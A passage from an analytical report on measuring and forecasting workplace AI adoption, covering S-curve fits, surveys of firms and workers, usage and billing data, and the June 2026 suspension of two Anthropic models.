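| Odds, second quarter of 2030 | 3.0541 × e^(4 × 0.513) = 23.8 | 0.8248 × e^(4 × 0.288) = 2.61 |
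| Use, second quarter of 2030 | 60 × 23.8 / 24.8 = 58% | 100 × 2.61 / 3.61 = 72% |
| Fastest growth | early 2024 | around the end of 2026 |

Between the two surveys, the curves are never more than about 0.6 percentage points apart. The survey results for the six quarters in between all lie below both curves, by as much as 4 points, so they are too noisy to show which ceiling is right. But the curves differ by 14 points in 2030, and in only one of them had growth already started to slow before the first survey.

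The choice of surveys matters as much as the choice of ceiling. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the website for the same survey, has a newer result, with use at work down to 40.5% in August 2026.

| Surveys used | 2030 forecast, ceiling of 60% | 2030 forecast, ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 and second quarter 2026 | 58% | 72% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 and second quarter 2026 | 59% | 81% |
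| Third quarter 2024 and August 2026 | 51% | 55% |

The August result also provides a test of the method. The two curves from the first row both predicted about 47% for that quarter, more than 6 points too high only three months ahead. A forecast of no change would have been closer. This is a single test, and the drop may turn out to be noise. Surveys had already disagreed about whether AI use at work was rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* describes one team that recorded a fall while Bick and colleagues and the polling company Gallup recorded rises. The ceiling also depends on how use is defined. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, and its figure for August 2026 was 53%.

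Other AI series give very different speeds. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a k of 0.25 for nine annual McKinsey surveys of companies, and a k of 0.13 with a midpoint in 2030 for the share of American job postings on Indeed that involve AI. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, its own model uses 0.85. If all three are annual rates, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take 18, 34 and 5 years respectively. Some of the spread reflects real differences, since a company's first use of machine learning and its hiring of AI specialists are different events. But the spread also lets forecasters pick a series that supports the fast or slow adoption they want to predict.

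### Forecasting by analogy

Before a product goes on sale there are no sales data to fit, so companies often borrow p and q from older products. Frank Bass and colleagues asked managers whether satellite television subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The forecasts looked promising, but the researchers could check them against only five observations.

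Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test with American sales records for consumer electronics. They used 23 products launched before 1995 as possible analogies to forecast the yearly sales of 21 later ones, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones, and checked the forecasts against 210 observations. They measured the average miss as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

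| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 103% and 69% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The five most similar older products | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |
| Regression on product traits | 54% |
| The best analogy, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| A Bass curve fitted to the product's own sales, with hindsight | 14% |

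Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on a random one, even though the researchers had scored every product on traits such as price, portability and usefulness to a small business. Averaging several analogies helped, but using more than five or six added little. For smartphones, a Bass curve fitted afterward to actual sales was off by only 2%, but even the best of the 23 analogies was off by 45%.

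The errors would have been larger in practice, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated each product's ceiling from its own later sales. But sales include replacements and second purchases, which makes them harder to forecast than adoption. The regressions, based on older products, underestimated the imitation coefficient q by 0.26 on average because q was higher for the newer products. The researchers suggest that faster word of mouth over the internet may be a reason.

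Forecasting AI adoption at work from the personal computer relies on a single analogy, chosen because the two seem similar. In this test, choosing an analogy that way worked about as well as picking an old product at random. If diffusion has continued to speed up, the forecast would probably be too slow.

### When curve fitting works

Some evidence also supports S-curves. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) re-estimates three trend lines without the data for 2007 to 2014 and checks them against those years. The logistic (S-shaped) curve had an average error of 12%, compared with 16% for an exponential trend and 25% for a straight line. The test was not fully out of sample, though, because the researchers chose the curve's assumed ceiling partly for how well it fitted data that included the test years.

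Growth is much easier to forecast when its ceiling is known. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and if the final level is certain, progress towards it can show roughly when growth will slow. Some epidemiologists use the rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling. AI use at work has passed 40%, which is more than a third of any possible ceiling, since the ceiling cannot exceed 100%. Yet the forecasts for 2030 still range from 51% to 81%. Sandberg and colleagues would trust the rule only where independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and there is no such evidence for AI use at work.

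The ceiling could also rise as AI systems improve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the error from ignoring this "low ceiling bias" and replaces the single logistic curve with three successive ones, for older machine learning, generative AI and future autonomous systems. This is plausible, but the forecaster must guess the size of the third wave before it arrives. The evidence on more flexible models is mixed. In *Forecasting* (2020), a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Mariangela Guidolin reports that a Bass model with a growing ceiling, which she helped develop, forecasts significantly better than the basic version. But Van den Bulte and Lilien found, using data on six innovations, that extra free parameters made the estimates drift more. The added flexibility may well be worth it with long, detailed sales records, but it probably isn't with nine surveys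 of AI use.

The best defence is to forecast a range and to test whether the range is honest. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 51 products and technologies. They ran a hindcast from each past date in turn, using about five years of data, and compared the actual errors with the errors their model predicted. For the simplest version, the formula is

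expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/n)

where K is the year-to-year volatility, τ the number of years ahead and n the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term is future noise, and the second comes from having estimated the trend on few data. With n = 5, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. The ranges held up reasonably well.

However, costs are easier to forecast than adoption because they tend to fall at a steady percentage rate and the forecaster doesn't have to guess a ceiling. Lafond and colleagues also made the task easier by using the true figures for future production in their forecasts. AI adoption data cover about two years and contain no completed curve, so forecasters cannot yet run this kind of test on them. They could run it on older technologies, using only the data up to the stage AI has reached.

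### What a forecaster can infer from a steep start

A steep early curve is good evidence that many people will soon be using the technology, but not that adoption will have a high ceiling. Of the two curves fitted to AI use at work, the one with the lower ceiling has the larger growth rate, k, because a curve that must flatten soon has to be steeper to pass through the same points. In the marketing literature, Van den Bulte and Lilien describe the same trade-off between the ceiling and q, the imitation coefficient in the Bass model.

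Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, because such estimates tend to be about twice the current level and the true ceiling is often much higher. The estimate may be too high, however, if the technology meets resistance early. They also suggest treating the estimated date of the inflection point as the earliest likely date. Forecasters who see growth slow should therefore be reluctant to announce that the boom is over, as Modis's internet forecast illustrates.

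The range of forecasts may be precise enough for a government or an employer to act on. In every forecast in the table, at least half of American workers use AI for their jobs in 2030, so a workplace rule that would be worthwhile at 50% is worth drafting now. A training programme that is worthwhile only at 80% is risky. All of these forecasts assume that use will keep rising, because they use logistic curves, which cannot fall, but measured use at work fell by almost 5 points in the latest survey.

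## Surveys of AI use by workers and firms

Between May and August 2026, the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose from 20.6% to 23.2%, while use at work fell in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which Bick and colleagues run. Both results could be true, since some workers may have stopped using AI while more firms started. But the surveys also have different respondents and questions, and a change in either can look like a change in AI use.

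### What each survey counts

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the largest of these surveys. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year, divides it into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the survey every 12 weeks. The sample excludes farms, railways and public administration. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use AI in the next six months.

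Answering the Census Bureau's survey is voluntary, and only about one business in ten does. According to a poster on the National Academies website, one pooled round of extra questions on AI received about 117,000 replies. The Bureau weights the replies to match the sample by state, industry and size, but it cannot correct for a firm's interest in AI. If keen users of AI are more likely to answer, the published share of firms using it is too high, though a constant bias would have little effect on the trend.

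The RPS surveys workers instead of firms. Each quarter the survey company Qualtrics collects about 5,000 online responses from adults aged 18 to 64, and the researchers weight them to match the government's monthly household survey. The question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It specifies no time period or minimum amount of use, so a worker who drafts one email a month with a chatbot can truthfully answer yes.

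The third source is the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In November 2025 the bank asked 1,032 of them which of seven kinds of AI their firms used. These included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The headline figure weights each firm by its number of employees, so it is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. A factory with 5,000 staff and one AI-guided robot counts as 5,000 such workers.

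Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note published in April, put the three side by side.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| RPS | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| SBU | Workers whose firm uses LLMs | 54% |
| SBU | Workers whose firm uses any of the seven kinds of AI | 78% |

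Allen thinks firm size is the most likely reason for most of the spread. Large firms use AI more and employ more people, but nearly 90% of the BTOS replies come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% of the SBU replies. Size cannot account for the whole gap, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on a special round of AI questions, weights the bureau's replies by employment, which raises the share using AI only from 18% to 32%. That leaves 46 of the 60 points between the BTOS and the SBU. Even without weighting, the SBU figure is 69%.

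The rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. A list of seven technologies jogs the memory better than a yes-or-no question, and an executive may know of a project that the person filling in a Census form has never heard of. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, whereas a few years ago firms worried about security may have played it down. If so, part of the growth in such surveys comes from firms being more willing to admit that they use AI.

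The special round also gives a rare measure of AI use by workers whose employers have not adopted it. Workers used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms staff used AI although the business had not adopted it. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%, so at least 9% of workers were in such firms. Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves report such high adoption. But the Census figures come from firms, so they include only use the respondent knew about, and staff in other firms may well use AI without the respondent's knowledge. Asking this pair of questions every quarter would give a better sign of an adaptation gap than any headline adoption rate, though a firm that has not adopted AI may still have rules about it.

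### Changes of wording and of sample

Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, puts AI use at 10% of firms in September 2025, when the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covered only the use of AI in "producing goods or services". In November the bureau began asking about AI use in any of a firm's "business functions", including marketing, accounting and brainstorming, and the share was 17.3%.

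A forecaster's alert for any rise of 3 points within three months would have triggered in November, when most of the change came from the new wording of the question. On the old wording, adoption had taken a full year to rise by 3.9 points. The rewording also distorted comparisons between industries. According to Allen, the reported rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services, and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. Manufacturing's larger percentage increase more likely reflects AI that manufacturers were already using in their offices, which the old question did not cover, than a boom in factory adoption.

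The Census Bureau did not run both versions of the question on the same firms. Doing so for a few months would have shown how much of the jump came from the wording. The Bureau also could not compare the versions in consecutive surveys, because the federal shutdown stopped collection for six weeks and the new question started when collection resumed on 17 November.

The old series had already given a misleading signal in the other direction. Willison (2026) recalls in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the investment firm Apollo published a chart in September 2025 that appeared to show AI adoption falling at large companies. The rate among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The dip may have been real, but it did not last. Under the new wording, the rate for firms of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7%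 in early October.

The BTOS changed its wording a second time on 19 October 2026, and now asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The change follows a September presidential order telling departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which is described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). It seems to have done little damage so far. In the fortnightly results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of firms used AI in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but Goldschlag puts the standard error for a single industry at 1 to 3 points, so that could be chance. The rise in "do not know" answers, to 13.9% according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They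 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), is more worrying, although nobody has established that the new name caused it.

The Census Bureau's annual change of sample may also affect measured adoption. The old sample was retired on 26 July 2026. In its last 34 weeks on the broader wording, measured adoption rose by 4.2 points, from 17.3% to 21.5%. It then rose by 3.1 points in the next 12 weeks, about twice the pace. Firms may have begun adopting AI faster, or the new sample may contain firms more inclined to use it. Only a longer run of data will distinguish these explanations.

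The latest figure for all firms is thus 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. For workers it is the 40.5% from August, down from 45.2% in May. Chance alone probably did not produce that fall. The four RPS rounds up to May 2026 had about 13,900 employed respondents between them, or 3,500 each. With simple random samples of that size, the standard error of a difference between two rounds is

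√(0.452 × 0.548 / 3,500 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 3,500) ≈ 1.2 points

The fall of 4.7 points is nearly four times the standard error. Weighting makes the true error larger, but even if it doubled the variance, the fall would be almost three standard errors. The remaining explanations are a real decline or a change in who answered. A real decline could be seasonal, though there was no similar dip in August 2025.

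### How much people use it

AI's share of working time has grown more steadily. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the RPS, three measures rose between the third quarter of 2024 and mid-2026.

| | 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
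| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough measure of how much each weekly user relies on AI. AI assisted with 14.5% of a weekly user's work hours in 2024 and 16.1% in 2026, or 5.8 and 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, assuming that users work as long as everyone else. Across all workers, assisted hours rose by 54%, with about three-quarters of that growth coming from new users and a quarter from heavier use. The time saved per assisted hour may have fallen slightly, from about 23 minutes to 21.

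These figures also suggest how much time the average worker would lose if AI vanished. A saving of 2.2% is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. The saving is self-reported, and treating it as the loss assumes that people can still do the work the old way, which becomes less likely the longer they go without practising. Some workers could lose much more than the average, such as a payroll clerk who does the whole job through one tool.

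Other measures also show infrequent use. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among executives in the SBU, the largest group (35%) used AI for up to an hour a week.

Most firms using AI have changed little to accommodate it. In the special Census round of late 2025 and early 2026, 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports from the same round that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, while 15% had built new workflows. The firms with new workflows are the closest parallel in the data to the factories that were rebuilt around electric motors. Since 18% of firms used AI, they make up about 2.7% of all firms.

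Among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But firms where AI had taken over any tasks are only about a tenth of adopters, so that 7.1% is roughly one American firm in 800. Among the firms asked, the share reporting no effect of AI on their total headcount barely changed, from 94.6% in early 2024 to 95.7% two years later.

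These deeper measures may be more useful than adoption for spotting trouble early. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more on reorganising around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Workers' use of AI in their tasks had no significant link to job cuts after accounting for those two factors. But the Census Bureau has asked its detailed AI questions only twice, two years apart, which is too rarely to give early warning.

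### Whether exposure scores predicted where AI would spread

Before much adoption data existed, economists tried to predict which jobs AI would affect by scoring how well its abilities matched each occupation's tasks. Several of these exposure scores date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so comparing them with later use is a fair test of them. Such tests are uncommon in this field.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed and three co-authors used the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. They asked respondents for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation in a government database, and asked which tasks they did and which of those they did with generative AI. AI exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. For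 occupations, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 for the worst score and 0.73 for the best. A correlation of 0.73 is useful, but someone choosing a score in 2021 would not have known which one would perform best.

Clerical and administrative jobs had lower AI adoption than their high exposure scores implied, and the paper suggests that modest technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy may hold those workers back. Jobs with a lot of autonomy had higher adoption than their scores implied. Exposure scores measure what AI could do, but institutions and managers also influence whether workers use it. Regulators can therefore use the scores to judge where AI may spread, but not when.

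Adoption is also shallow within most kinds of work. One occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70%, but no task does. Two people doing nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all, and an exposure score misses this because it gives both the same number. Experience seems to be part of the reason. Workers who do one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too, and the researchers think this may be because people learn the tool once and then apply it across their work. If they are right, existing users will use AI for more of their tasks for some time even if no new workers adopt it, and a count of adopters would miss that growth.

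The paper warns against estimating which jobs use AI from the text of chatbot conversations, a popular substitute for surveys. The software that classifies these conversations seldom has information on the user's occupation, so it puts a lawyer revising a contract and a student polishing an essay in the same category. Such software labelled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

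### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The BTOS question about the next six months is the best candidate in these surveys for a leading indicator of adoption, because firms ought to know something about their own plans and anyone can check the outcome half a year later. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) issued in July 2026, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later, overall and by industry, from 2023 to 2026.

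Firms' forecasts of their AI use were too high at first, then briefly too low, and have recently been close. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and by spring 2026 the actual share was slightly above 21%. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve, but caution that they need a longer series to confirm it.

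An average error of 2 points is substantial relative to adoption, which rose on the old wording from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, or 1.6 points per half-year. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 1.6 points on average, so the 2-point figure cannot show whether firms' expectations were more accurate than that. Published figures allow a rough comparison between firms' expectations and the no-change forecast.

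| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Using it six months later | Error of firms' forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | at least 4.6% | 4.2% | at least 0.4 | 0.5 |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21% | 20.6% | under 1 | 3.3 |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | at most about 23% | 24.6% | at least about 1.6 | 4.8 |

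The first row applies the growth rates above to the 3.7%. For the second row, Goldschlag reported at the time that firms expected a rise of about 4 points. The expectation in the last row is an upper limit because the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives only a range of 20% to 23% for all the surveys between December and May.

In 2023 the firms' forecasts were about as accurate as a forecast of no change. They have been much more accurate since the question became broader, but firms in early April 2026 underestimated growth again. Highfill and Samuels published before that outcome, so "close to expected" may have described only one half-year of accurate forecasts. The new sample may also have added to the miss, since different firms made the forecast and reported the outcome.

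An early-warning indicator would be most valuable if it caught a change in the pace of adoption. Goldschlag found one case where the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, nearly six months before current use sped up at the start of 2025. This is a single turning point, identified after the event, and the Census Bureau introduced a new sample on 12 August 2024, which may have caused the change. But a sample of firms keener on AI would probably have raised current use at the same time, and current use stayed on its old trend, so the signal is more likely real than not.

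The accuracy of firms' forecasts varied greatly between industries. At the end of 2025, professional services and financial firms, already among the heaviest users of AI, still underestimated how much their use would grow by the spring. Some of this variation must be noise, because the standard error for a single industry is about as large as the average miss. National totals can also hide mistakes, because if a hundred firms plan to adopt AI but don't, and another hundred adopt it without having planned to, the national forecast looks perfect even though all 200 firms were wrong. Each business answers every 12 weeks for a year, so the Census Bureau could run a harder test by matching a firm's forecast with its own answer 24 weeks later.

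This indicator has also lost part of its record because the survey questions were reworded. Forecasts that firms made between April and September 2025 cannot be scored properly, because the old question ended before the dates they covered. Forecasts from the middle of 2026 must be compared with outcomes that firms report under the name "Super Intelligence". Even with a perfect record, the indicator would give only six months' notice, much less than the three years that researchers on banking crises look for.

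### Motives, and what followed

Highfill and Samuels also tested whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked firms why they used AI between 2016 and 2018. The most common reasons were improving quality or reliability, replacing outdated processes, automating workers' tasks, and offering a wider range of goods or services. The economists compared the strength of each motive in an industry with that industry's later output, inputs and productivity.

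The clearest link was that industries where firms wanted to widen their range had relatively faster growth in productivity, both per worker and across all inputs. Where firms wanted to automate, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries, although they used more capital and bought in fewer services. Results for the other motives were mixed. With several motives and several outcomes, a few significant links would appear by chance, and industry averages can hide effects when only a minority of firms in each industry used AI. Highfill and Samuels acknowledge that some early adopters may have reached their goals without the data being able to show it. A forecaster who took the automation motive in 2019 as an early sign of job losses would have found little support in the later data.

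*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a related BEA paper by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, found that output since 2020 had grown more strongly in the industries and states where workers reported more AI use. The BTOS industry figures, which come from firms, did not show this pattern. This favours surveying workers rather than firms, or at least collecting more detailed data. But the data on AI use come from 2025 and early 2026, after most of the growth, so the pattern may instead reflect thriving industries adopting AI sooner. The paper presents its estimates as descriptive.

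### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

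People who forecast large effects from AI but have seen none so far might be right, since the firms that electrified early also waited a long time for their gains. They could equally be optimistic out of habit. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity on companies' earnings calls were about future gains, but the share would look the same if companies had made the same promises every year.

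Survey teams can check finance chiefs' year-ahead forecasts of familiar business quantities against what happened. This helps show that respondents take the questions seriously, but it is weak evidence about their AI forecasts, because finance chiefs have seen many years of sales figures and have no earlier case of generative AI to learn from. The BTOS record suggests that this learning starts with errors, since firms at first misjudged even their own adoption.

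Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while employers expect a decrease. The outcome will not be known until about the end of 2028.

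## Usage, spending and outage records as signs of dependence

Surveys can show how many firms use AI, but not how well those firms would manage without it. Outage records, customers' bills and AI companies' usage logs give better evidence of this, because they show what people did rather than what they remember doing. Each covers only some of the steps between a model's release and dependence on it.

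### Steps that someone could date

| Step | What would date it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The supplier's announcement | Public |
| First paid use | An invoice or card payment | Suppliers and payment companies, who publish totals |
| Use in production | Requests that arrive automatically from a company's own software | Suppliers, who publish samples |
| Delegation without review | The point at which staff stop checking the output | The company itself, if anyone |
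| Loss of the fallback | A failed attempt to do the task the old way | Usually nobody, until an interruption |

The first two steps can take less than a day. GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to its Copilot coding assistant on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, moved to the newest one within two months. By comparison, a new version of Apple's operating system took about five weeks to reach half of eligible iPhones and about five months to reach 70%. Developers on OpenRouter can often change models by editing a line of code, so they probably switch much faster than a bank or a hospital would.

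The steps can come in a different order. A firm may lose its fallback the day its only bookkeeper retires, even if someone still checks every figure the AI produces.

### What Anthropic's logs contain

The Anthropic Economic Index is the most detailed public series on business use of AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) contains the first data on companies that connect Claude to their own software through its application programming interface (API). An AI model sorted anonymised records from August 2025 into "automation", in which the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmentation", in which the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it. Automation made up 77% of the API records and augmentation 12%. On Claude.ai, the chat website, the split was nearly even.

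A high automated share is weak evidence that people are delegating work without reviewing it. The record ends when Claude returns its answer, so it would not include an employee checking a hundred invoices the next morning. Appel and colleagues describe output going straight to customers or other software, which is plausible for a support chatbot, but their data do not show how often this happens.

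Changes in the series are also hard to interpret. On Claude.ai, the automated share rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the trend towards automation. But when Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to classify the August conversations, the automated share was also 45%, so changing the classifier made as much difference as the three months from August to November.

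The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the automated share of API traffic fell sharply by February. Businesses may have become more careful, but a change in the mix of products is at least as likely an explanation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to a large share of the API sample, and programmers often direct it step by step. A forecaster who had used the earlier 77% share as a baseline for dependence would have seen dependence appear to fall while companies were using Claude for more of their work.

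Concentration has been steadier. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of API traffic in August 2025, 32% in November and 33% in February. Fixing software errors alone made up a tenth of the November records. If Claude disappeared, the first problems would probably appear in a few kinds of work, especially programming.

The latest edition (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, measures how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code score 0.37 points higher than those in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same kind of task. Producing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, linked their answers to their usage, and found that people who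 delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these self-assessments cannot rule out skill erosion, which would leave many workers less able to do the work without AI.

The index covers only one supplier, Anthropic. Its API sample leaves out companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider, and the August 2025 chat sample left out business accounts. The survey respondents were far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women. Most importantly, the published data do not track individual companies, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long a typical customer took to go from first payment to production.

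### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic has published figures on whether its staff could still check AI's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

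Suppose an employee has one day a week to check AI output that would take two and a half days to read. The employee can read at most 40% of it, and if the output doubles while checking time stays the same, the share falls to 20%. The ratio of required reading time to available time would be a good indicator of delegation without review, because it can rise above 1, where full checking is impossible, before anything goes wrong. However, a high ratio does not prove that checking has become worse, because a summary or an automatic test can replace some of the reading.

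Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That is possible, but Anthropic makes the tools, employs many of the people most skilled with them and has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Nobody has yet shown that other companies follow its path, or how many years behind they are.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Reduced hiring could gradually leave a company unable to work without AI, with no visible disruption, because the people who know the old procedure leave and nobody learns it after them. Interviews with Anthropic's own customers cannot show how common this is.

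### What bills can show

Ramp, a corporate card company, publishes the share of its customers that pay for AI. Epoch AI reweighted the figures by industry and in 2025 put the national share at nearly 40%, when the Census Bureau's figure for firms using AI was about 10%. Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance, and they may also be early adopters in general. Payment data leave out free accounts, and they show when a firm first paid for a product but not how the firm used it.

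A supplier's net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. In June 2026 PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. According to Sacra, a research company that covers private firms, the figure to the end of September was about 900%. By that figure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, and PitchBook's estimate was too low by a factor of at least five.

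Such growth is strong evidence of heavy use, but a customer that spends nine times as much may still be able to change suppliers in an afternoon. Revenue per customer also does not show how concentrated revenue is or how many firms rely on Anthropic indirectly. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and that together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Where a large customer resells Claude inside its own product, many other firms rely on Anthropic without appearing in its accounts.

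### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot the same day, so people without an Anthropic contract also lost access. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July. Fable 5 came back gradually, and Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations, according to MLex (2026).

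The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a mild test of dependence. Customers kept every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's latest until that week. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, which is why the advisory company Gartner expected limited immediate effects (*Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*). If paid use had moved to Fable 5 at a steady pace over the two months Epoch AI observed for earlier models, about 5% would have moved by then. Enthusiasts may have switched faster, but three days is hardly enough time for a company's staff to forget how they worked before.

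Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its weaker models. It recommended ranking each affected process by how critical it was, how independently the AI acted, whether its actions could be reversed and how much the process needed that particular model. Some work could move to another supplier, and some would have to go back to people. If many companies ranked their processes this way every year and published the totals, the totals would measure dependence directly. Gartner sells this kind of advice, so it has a financial interest in the warning.

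There is little public evidence of what customers lost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that such government actions could harm its reputation, but the article gives no measured loss. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in July that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable, without giving data on how many had left. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that lifting the ban undid half to three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic's share sale, but this estimate concerns investors more than customers.

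*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the following quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown and blames less popular models, Fable's data-retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI. With so many possible causes, nobody can say how much the withdrawal contributed to the slowdown.

### Release intervals and approval times

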